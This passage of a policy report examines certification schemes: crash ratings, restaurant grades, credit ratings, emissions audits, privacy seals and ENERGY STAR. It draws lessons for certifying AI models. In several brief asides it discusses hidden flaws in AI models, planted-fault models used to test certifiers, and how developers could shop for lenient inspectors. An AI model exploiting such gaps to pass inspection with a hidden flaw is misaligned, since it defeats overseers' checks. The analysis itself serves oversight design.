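Many cars did badly because their makers had not designed them for an impact so far to one side, as The Autopian's *A New Crash Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts* recounts. Carmakers then extended the reinforcement behind the bumper and connected the upper rails to the main frame, among other structural changes, according to I-CAR's *Changing Structures For Safer Small Overlap Frontal Crash* (2015), a notice for the repair trade. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that sellers improved their products, since anyone can take a car apart and see the extra steel.

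The changes seem to have saved lives. The institute's study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared deaths in frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, though the 5% could be due to chance. So nearly all of the measurable benefit came from moving from poor to acceptable.

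IIHS was evaluating its own test here, and cars that do well in it may be better built in other ways too. Its larger claim, that carmakers' responses to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives, deserves more suspicion. IIHS reached this estimate by calculating how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. But new regulations, lawsuits and ordinary engineering progress would surely have made some of those cars safer without any ratings.

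The test also covered only the driver's side, so a carmaker could earn a good rating without protecting the front passenger equally well. In 2017 IIHS added a passenger-side test to make sure both sides improved.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. The scheme was largely mandatory, because county officials inspected every restaurant and many cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards.

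*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the best-known and most disputed study of these cards, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital cases of food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the fall in hospital cases, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner. For years the study was a standard example of disclosure improving quality.

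Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and could not confirm the health effect. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began. Illness fell steeply across the region when the outbreak ended, which made the new grade cards look effective. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, they found the same apparent effect. They also objected that the original analysis left out the most common food-borne pathogen after salmonella, and that a few outbreaks cause most hospital cases, so a short period of data can easily produce a false result.

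In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion but reported that the decline was clear only when compared with central and northern California. Compared with the rest of Southern California, it was not statistically significant. The 20% figure could be right only if the cards in Los Angeles had also reduced illness in neighbouring counties almost immediately, which Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned in their response.

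The challengers have the stronger argument about hospital cases, but the grades may still have had an effect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that methods which avoid false alarms are too weak to detect even a substantial benefit in these data. The argument over hospital cases also leaves open whether kitchens became cleaner. Inspection scores did rise, but the inspectors knew that their scores now determined a grade.

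Evidence from New York City gives some support to restaurant grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports research finding that Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grades began, compared with the five years before. Because the comparison includes only one city, something else that changed in New York at the time could be responsible.

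Making such a scheme voluntary changes who shows a grade. Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to post their grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need them. The Los Angeles results, even if they are sound, are therefore weak evidence of what a voluntary mark would do.

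### Certifiers who answer to someone

Two further cases have no good measurements of quality before and after. They are interesting because certifiers have strong reasons to be careful even though the inspected business usually chooses and pays them.

Kosher food meets the requirements of Jewish dietary law, and a shopper usually cannot tell by looking or tasting whether a factory followed them. According to the summary of Lytton (2013), *Kosher*, kosher meat in the United States was notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and murder at the start of the twentieth century. More than 300 private certifiers now supervise kosher food. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, buyers once often did not know which rabbi had supervised a product, and in many cases no rabbi had. Certification agencies changed this by putting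 their own symbols on packages. Shoppers learned to recognise the symbols, so each agency now had a reputation to lose.

Some of those shoppers look for products that are labelled *pareve*, meaning free of milk and meat, but list a dairy ingredient, and they tell each other which agencies are reliable (Food Safety News, *Kosher certification a model for improving private food safety audits*, 2013). They are a small minority, since religious Jews make up 8% of the people who buy kosher food in the United States (Jewish Book Council, *Kosher*, 2013). The other 92% benefit from checking they would never do themselves.

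The agencies also watch each other. Several other agencies may have approved the ingredients in a cake, and the agency that certifies the cake cannot visit every supplier. If another agency carelessly approves an emulsifier that isn't kosher, the cake isn't kosher either, yet the box carries the symbol of an agency that did nothing wrong. The cake's certifier therefore has good reason to find out which agencies are careless and stop accepting their approvals, and unlike a shopper, it has the expertise to judge them.

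Lytton's evidence is historical and institutional. Nobody seems to have published the share of kosher-certified products that break the rules, which would be the most useful figure to have.

Web certificates have a more powerful supervisor, the browser maker. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it needs evidence that the site really belongs to the address in the address bar. Companies called certificate authorities check this and issue a digital certificate to the site's owner. The owner has little reason to look for a strict authority, and visitors almost never know which one a site uses. But each browser contains a list of the authorities it trusts. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, that authority's new certificates produce warnings instead of connections, and its customers have to go elsewhere.

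Browser makers have withdrawn trust from large certificate issuers. In 2017 Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the biggest issuers, after a series of improperly issued certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* reproduces a statement in which Google's security team cited six years of "compliance failures" and unmet promises to improve. Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set their own cut-off dates, all in November 2024, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. Writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said the company was disappointed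 and committed to doing better.

Google applied the penalty only to certificates issued after the cut-off. Older ones kept working, which gave sites time to switch. Limiting the damage to bystanders made the threat easier to carry out, because Google could punish one company without breaking a large part of the web.

The system has obvious limits. Six years is a long time to tolerate failures, and Symantec's fate evidently did not deter Entrust. A handful of browser makers also hold a great deal of power over other companies. And the certificates cover only a narrow claim, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a website he owns.

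### Conditions the successes share

Cases chosen because they worked cannot prove which of their features mattered. Still, several features recur.

Somebody finds out when a certified product is bad. eBay received complaints from buyers, IIHS could count deaths in cars it had rated good, and browser makers could examine public records of the certificates each authority issued. Where evidence of harm is sparse, as with hospital cases in Los Angeles, even specialists disagree about whether a scheme works. A hidden flaw in an AI model may leave no evidence until someone triggers it.

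The inspections behind these marks and ratings measure something related to what buyers care about. Carmakers that redesigned their cars for the small-overlap crash test also made real crashes less deadly. On eBay, the badge had less effect in categories where its criteria had little to do with customers' satisfaction.

Sellers know how to improve, and the standard is close enough to be worth reaching. The eBay sellers who responded most were just below the threshold. Carmakers had to spend money on stronger structures, but the science needed to build them already existed.

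The standard also has to change over time. The original IIHS test stopped distinguishing between new cars once nearly all of them earned a good rating, so the institute had to look for crashes the test didn't cover.

A mark can bring a reward even if not every buyer studies it. eBay put its badge in the search results, where buyers were already looking. Ford could require a supplier to have ISO 14001 certification whatever car buyers thought of it. A small group of strict customers keeps kosher agencies alert for everyone else. Browsers reject distrusted certificates on behalf of users who have never heard of certificate authorities.

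Finally, the certifier loses more than it gains by being lenient. Insurers fund IIHS and pay out after crashes, so overrating a dangerous car would be against their interests. A kosher agency that approves too much can lose the trust of shoppers and other agencies. Entrust depended on fees from the websites it certified, but browser makers ended that business.

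## What happens when the seller chooses and pays the inspector

Under the usual arrangement, known as seller-pays, a firm chooses and pays its own inspector, and it would usually rather pass than get an accurate result. Kosher agencies and web certificate authorities also take fees from the businesses they certify, but rival agencies can punish a careless kosher agency, and browser makers can punish a careless certificate authority. Most certifiers face no one with that much power over them.

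When the seller chooses and pays the inspector, unsound products can get certified in two ways. A seller may apply to several certifiers, hide the refusals and show buyers the one pass, which can work even if every certifier is honest. Certifiers may also become lenient to win business. Making refusals public would expose the hidden attempts but would not make a lenient certifier stricter, so the two problems need different remedies.

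### Trying until somebody says yes

Suppose an unsound product passes any one inspection with probability *b*, and inspectors make their mistakes independently. The product fails *k* inspections in a row with probability (1 − *b*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one inspector passes it is

1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ

With *b* at 0.10, an unsound product has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three certifiers and a 41% chance with five. Sound products gain much less from extra attempts, because nearly all of them pass the first time. If half of all products are sound, *a* is 0.95 and every seller is willing to try five certifiers, a product with a mark has a 71% chance of being sound, compared with 90% if each product is inspected only once. The incentive to make a product sound, calculated as before, drops from 0.72*V* to 0.42*V*, even though no certifier has lowered its standard.

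Fees deter unsound sellers less than they appear to. Each attempt is worth *b* times the premium to an unsound seller, however many have already failed. A seller who thought the first application was worth the fee should therefore keep applying until it passes or runs out of certifiers.

Real inspectors do not make independent mistakes. If they all run the same test on the same evidence, an unsound product that passes one inspection passes them all, and a seller whose product fails once has no reason to try another inspector. If each inspector misses different flaws, a seller who tries several is more likely to get a pass than the formula implies. The table shows an unsound product's chance of getting at least one pass when each inspector alone would pass 10% of unsound products.

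| How inspectors' verdicts relate | One inspector | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Identical for half of products, independent for the rest | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Independent | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| Each passes a different tenth of unsound products | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Certifiers who relied on different interpretability methods could end up near the bottom row. That variety would help if a model had to pass all five inspections, since every unsound model would fail at least four, but it is harmful if the developer needs only one pass and can choose the certifier.

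*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models how disagreement among agencies encourages issuers to shop for credit ratings, which are grades for how likely a borrower is to repay. In the model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, and the issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the best. The agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the issuer gains little by shopping. Their ratings of complex assets vary more, so the published ratings are too high on average even though no agency is biased. Adding agencies makes the overstatement worse.

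With a pass mark, too, a developer gains more from trying several certifiers when the certifiers' scores vary more. Suppose a model deserves a score of 50, the pass mark is 60, and certifiers' scores follow a bell curve centered on 50. A developer who tries five certifiers has an 11% chance of at least one pass if the standard deviation is 5 points, and a 58% chance if it is 10 points.

Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why inflated ratings became a problem in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argue that the assets being rated became more complicated. It was no secret that issuers shopped around for better ratings. Their presentation of the work quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, who said that a bank unhappy with Moody's could "try its luck with a competitor like S&P".

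McGuire also said that banks paid only if the agency delivered the rating they wanted. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment up front. Up-front payment weakens an agency's reason to please the client, but the client can still hide a disappointing rating. A public register of every application would prevent that. With the pass rates used above, anyone who could see that a product had passed one of five independent inspections and failed four would know it was almost certainly unsound.

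### When leniency wins customers

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds a second problem, that the agencies themselves may shade their ratings. In its model of competing agencies, an agency can attract business by understating risk, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Together these can make competition between agencies less efficient than having fewer of them.

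What holds an agency back is the business it would lose if investors caught it. In a much simplified version, a certifier that knows a product is unsound should still refuse it if

*q* × *R* > *F*

where *F* is the fee it would earn by passing the product, *R* is the value of its future business and *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the false pass. Suppose the fee is $1 million, future business is worth $20 million and the chance of exposure is 8%. The certifier expects to lose $1.6 million by cheating, so it stays honest. If a rival then takes half of its future business, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and cheating pays.

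Trusting buyers make the problem worse because sellers will pay more for a mark that customers believe. Bolton and colleagues predict more ratings inflation when more investors are trusting or when agencies expect less damage to their reputations, and they suggest that both may be true in a boom. Few borrowers default in good times, so few bad ratings come to light. For hidden flaws in AI models, *q* could be very low.

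Competition can also give certifiers a reason to protect their reputations, because customers can leave a certifier after a scandal only if they have another to use. A monopolist may therefore have little to fear from a bad reputation. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect of competition is stronger.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages and dealers to test cars' emissions. It fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can compete by passing cars but not by charging less. Most stations also do repairs, and a driver whose car fails may take years of repair business elsewhere. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, according to *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013).

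Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led stations to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

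Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. These results suggest that better mechanics do not explain the higher pass rates in busy areas.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a difference in how the test treats older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but doing so also unsets several indicators until the car has been driven more. The rules allowed two unset indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, which made this trick harder. Competition clearly raised pass rates among the older cars but hardly at all among the newer ones. So a test can protect against lenient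 inspectors by leaving them less room to cheat. Inspecting an AI model's internals currently leaves a lot of room, because somebody has to choose the layers, the prompts and the threshold.

New stations responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did. About 40% of new stations closed within a year, so they had little future business to protect and urgently needed customers. Government checks did not remove the problem, even though in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one per station, and revoked 66 licences.

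Each rival has a modest effect, and Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates without observing it. They cite earlier research on an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

### European approval for implants that did not exist

Makers of medical implants in Europe choose which government-authorised private body assesses their device, and they pay that body. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that had harmed patients, and found bodies willing to approve it. A Dutch journalist later presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh and received encouraging replies.

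Undercover tests like these cannot show how common lenient bodies were. But a manufacturer needed only one, because approval from any certification body let it sell throughout the European market. Under such a rule, how strict certifiers are on average matters less than how lenient a certifier the seller can find.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909, in a book he sold to readers. No regulation required anyone to use them, yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that the ratings changed bond yields, so buyers evidently learned something from them. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. S&P followed in July 1974.

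Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four years between the two switches as a natural comparison. They studied corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 that both agencies rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

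A general change in the economy cannot explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's, because it would have affected Moody's ratings too. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that S&P favoured paying customers.

But higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after rating agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. This suggests that S&P's earlier ratings had been too low. Accuracy may have improved because agencies consider a company's private information only when the company pays them. The two sets of findings are compatible if payment by issuers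 brought both better information and some pressure to be generous, though the rise in ratings alone cannot show which mattered more.

### What a third agency did to the other two

Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating market until Fitch grew into a serious rival. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries.

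A typical increase in Fitch's market share came with a one-step rating upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after Becker and Milbourn allowed for more differences between companies. Ratings rose more for companies with heavy debts, which care more about their ratings.

The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had about 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had about 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Bond prices also followed the ratings less closely.

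Certifier shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't hide a bad rating by going to Fitch. Companies that went to Fitch tended to have lower ratings from the other two, which is the opposite of the pattern across industries. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth having.

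Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and the default results rest on only 186 defaults. Still, Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries or in those where defaults were harder to predict. Competition has had the opposite effect in other markets. They cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered as a second agency, and in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right, while a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature.

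Issuers of structured products, which bundle mortgages and other debts into new securities, had more power over rating agencies than issuers of ordinary bonds did. An agency could not rate these products from public accounts, so an issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. Many of these products had top ratings when they collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The developer of a closed AI model has similar power, because a certifier cannot read the model's activations without the developer's permission.

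Income from services other than ratings can also influence a rating agency. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. After the Enron scandal, US law severely restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. A certifier that also sold safety tools or consulting to AI developers would have the same conflict, even if it charged nothing for the inspection.

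### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix a system in which the seller pays the inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water, and send the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their accreditation every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

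Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants carried on as before. For the selected plants, the researchers made four changes:

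- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

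The researchers also had engineers secretly repeat readings at plants that still chose their own auditors under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

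Some auditors did not record very low pollution even where it existed. Inventing a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring the actual low level, and it attracted no attention.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. Some cheating continued. Auditors still reported 39% of the assigned plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

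About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one in ten cases when a plant was slightly over the pollution limit, but in more than seven in ten when pollution was over ten times the limit. So honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up but made little difference to the rest.

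The size of the improvement is less certain than the change in the audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

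The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were tested as a package. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor could take a bribe if there were no repeat measurements, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will skip some of it.

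The repeat measurements raise *q*, the chance of exposure. In the earlier example, a certifier with a $1 million fee and $10 million of future business cheated when *q* was 8%. If somebody re-inspected one product in five and always caught a false pass, the certifier would expect to lose $2 million of future business by cheating, which is more than its fee, so it would refuse.

A second inspection of an AI model with the same method might repeat an honest mistake from the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An overseer of AI certifiers could do this with a planted-fault model, one deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. Because the overseer would already know about the flaw, this could catch careless certifiers as well as dishonest ones, at least for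 the kinds of flaws the overseer knew how to plant.

### Why sellers pay anyway

Buyers could pay the inspector instead, to limit the seller's influence, but this was hard to sustain for public ratings. An investor who bought a rating could pass it on to others, and agencies began charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread, as Becker and Milbourn note. A certification mark would be even harder to sell to buyers, because it has to be visible to be useful, and anyone who can see it has no reason to pay.

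In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, having investors order the ratings would remove the bias that arises when issuers shop for favorable ones, but the market for information could collapse. A somewhat biased certification may still be better than no inspection.

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) also offers an argument for letting sellers order the inspection. It compares certificates that sellers buy to prove their quality with inspections that buyers order when they are suspicious. In its model, certification paid for by sellers makes the market more transparent and earns the certifier more. A seller with a good product wants to prove it, so buyers can learn something even from a missing certificate. Buyers pay for an inspection only when they are in doubt, so a certifier that sells to them profits from leaving them in some doubt.

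However, the model assumes that certifiers tell the truth, which the Gujarat auditors failed to do. It supports letting sellers start and pay for certification, as long as something else keeps the certifier honest.

Buyers don't always want accurate ratings either. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing the incentive would not be enough to make them accurate. Investors who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it. "Ratings quality has surprisingly few friends," according to a statement quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Similarly, a company that has built its products on a certified AI model might not want the model to lose its certificate.

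Defenders of seller-pays also rely on reputation, with some evidence. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still small in many industries, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. This fits their own results, since reputation seems to work best when there are few agencies with a lot to lose. It protects buyers poorly in a crowded market of new certifiers, as happened with the New York stations.

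The strongest objection to seller-pays certification applies to the seller choosing the certifier, rather than to the seller paying. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a pool while someone else assigned the certifiers, so that no certifier depended on pleasing any developer. Insurers could fund the pool instead, if they would have to pay for any harm the models caused.

But the law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. A developer that dislikes its assigned certifier can decline a voluntary mark, or apply for a rival mark that lets it choose its certifier. So random assignment would work only if buyers could tell the two marks apart and paid more for the stricter one.

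## How standards become too lax to inform

A mark can be worthless even when the certifier is honest and sellers have no other certifier to try. The certifier may set a standard that almost every product meets, or stop checking whether products meet it.

### Why a monopolist might sell an empty mark

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors can earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. In the model, only sellers know the quality of their products at first, but the certifier can discover it at no cost. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and it keeps to both. Buyers can see which sellers have paid.

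An example in Guerra (2001), *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, shows why a certifier can earn more by being vague. Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and nothing to their sellers. If the certifier reveals the exact value of each product it inspects, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose products are worth less than $50 skip certification and sell for $25, the average value of an uncertified product. The other half pay the fee, so the certifier collects an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

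Now suppose the certificate reveals only that a product is not the very worst. Almost every product meets that standard, so buyers learn nothing and pay $50 for a certified product, the market average. Yet the certifier can charge almost $50, and every seller will pay, because a seller who refused would be the only one without a certificate and buyers would assume its product was worthless. The certifier collects about four times as much as before, and sellers keep almost nothing.

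This works only if buyers expect every seller to have the certificate and assume the worst of any seller without one. The salad dressing buyers in an earlier section were much less suspicious, so a real certifier probably couldn't charge as much for a certificate that reveals so little.

A competitor could also undermine the scheme. Suppose a second certifier offers to reveal exact values for $30. A seller with a $90 product would keep $60 by switching, so the sellers with the best products would leave. That would lower the average value of products with the empty mark and give more sellers reason to follow. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure. Competition among credit rating agencies seems to have had the opposite effect. Lizzeri's certifiers always follow their own rules, so they can compete only on fees and on what they reveal, whereas real certifiers can also compete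 by quietly ignoring their rules.

The flat fee matters too. According to *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023), a certifier that can charge more for a better certificate can reveal everything and earn just as much. In the example, it would charge $90 for proof that a product is worth $90 and $10 for proof that it is worth $10, which still averages $50. With a flat fee, it has to make the certificate attractive to both good and bad sellers, so it blurs the difference between them. This complicates proposals to have rating agencies charge fixed fees up front, because a certifier paid that way has less reason to lie but may have more reason to be vague. Pollrich and Strausz assume that certifiers are honest, so their model cannot show which effect is larger.

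Other changes to the assumptions make the result milder. Guerra found that if buyers have rough estimates of their own, a monopolist may offer several ranked grades, like hotel stars. In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, sellers choose how good to make their products. With a certifier, they make better products than they would without one, but not as good as if buyers could see quality for themselves. A bare minimum standard is also useful when some products are dangerous. If buyers expect the average product to harm them, they won't buy anything, and a certifier that screens out harmful products can revive trade.

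*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) probably comes closest of these models to an AI developer's situation. The seller doesn't know the quality of its own product. It chooses a test and can hide a bad result by pretending that the test was inconclusive. Some information reaches buyers, but sellers tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy. A monopoly certifier sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose, and tests fewer sellers. So competition may lower the standard here, even though it improved disclosure in Lizzeri's model. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more accurate by imposing a higher minimum standard.

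### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe let websites display its privacy seal, usually on pages where visitors entered personal details. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to regulating online privacy. TRUSTe initially required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said.

Edelman checked whether sites deserved TRUSTe's seal using independent data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a new email address to each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular websites, 5.4% of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Giving a single email address to one certified site,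 which offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers, led to 485 messages a week.

Sites with forms and downloads can fail in more ways than simple sites and may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman compared only these sites, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites failed, or about 1%, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999, so price doesn't explain why BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. But examining applicants this carefully was slow, and BBBOnLine built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

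TRUSTe rarely punished its members. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that reported two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned away 12% of applicants on average, and that every site it certified had to change something first. It denied that SiteAdvisor was an authority on privacy. It said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme, and that a third had been on the member list by mistake. It also said it had expelled a company called Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued. But Edelman notes that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. The New York case revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people despite promising not to.

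TRUSTe had a point about the tests, because its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or cover the software it offered. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honest business, and few would have known what the rules left out. TRUSTe also acknowledged that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

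Websites still kept paying for the seal, and the membership records fit Edelman's explanation that some visitors are slow to notice when a seal becomes less trustworthy. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% of the full list in January 2006. Respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse ones could then exploit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Edelman had no tests from the earlier years and had to assume that the bad sites of 2006 had always been bad.

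In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (*Why So Skeptical?*, 2024) found that people became more sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility, and then trusted the company displaying it less. Such scepticism would hurt an honest company with a discredited seal, but it doesn't help visitors who don't know that a seal is unreliable.

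In November 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified sites. The charge concerned missing checks, so it doesn't show how many of those sites were breaking the rules. *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (Listokin, 2015) studied the 10,000 most visited websites and found some evidence that certified sites later had worse privacy and security than similar uncertified ones. That result depended on how privacy was measured, so it only weakly supports Edelman's result.

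### The gas-powered alarm clock

An agency with no profit motive can also grant a label too freely. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products and applied for the ENERGY STAR label. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of the products, rejected two and did not respond about the other three.

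One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, described in its application as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". An automated system had handled the application, and officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner was also approved. Its picture on the fake company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes.

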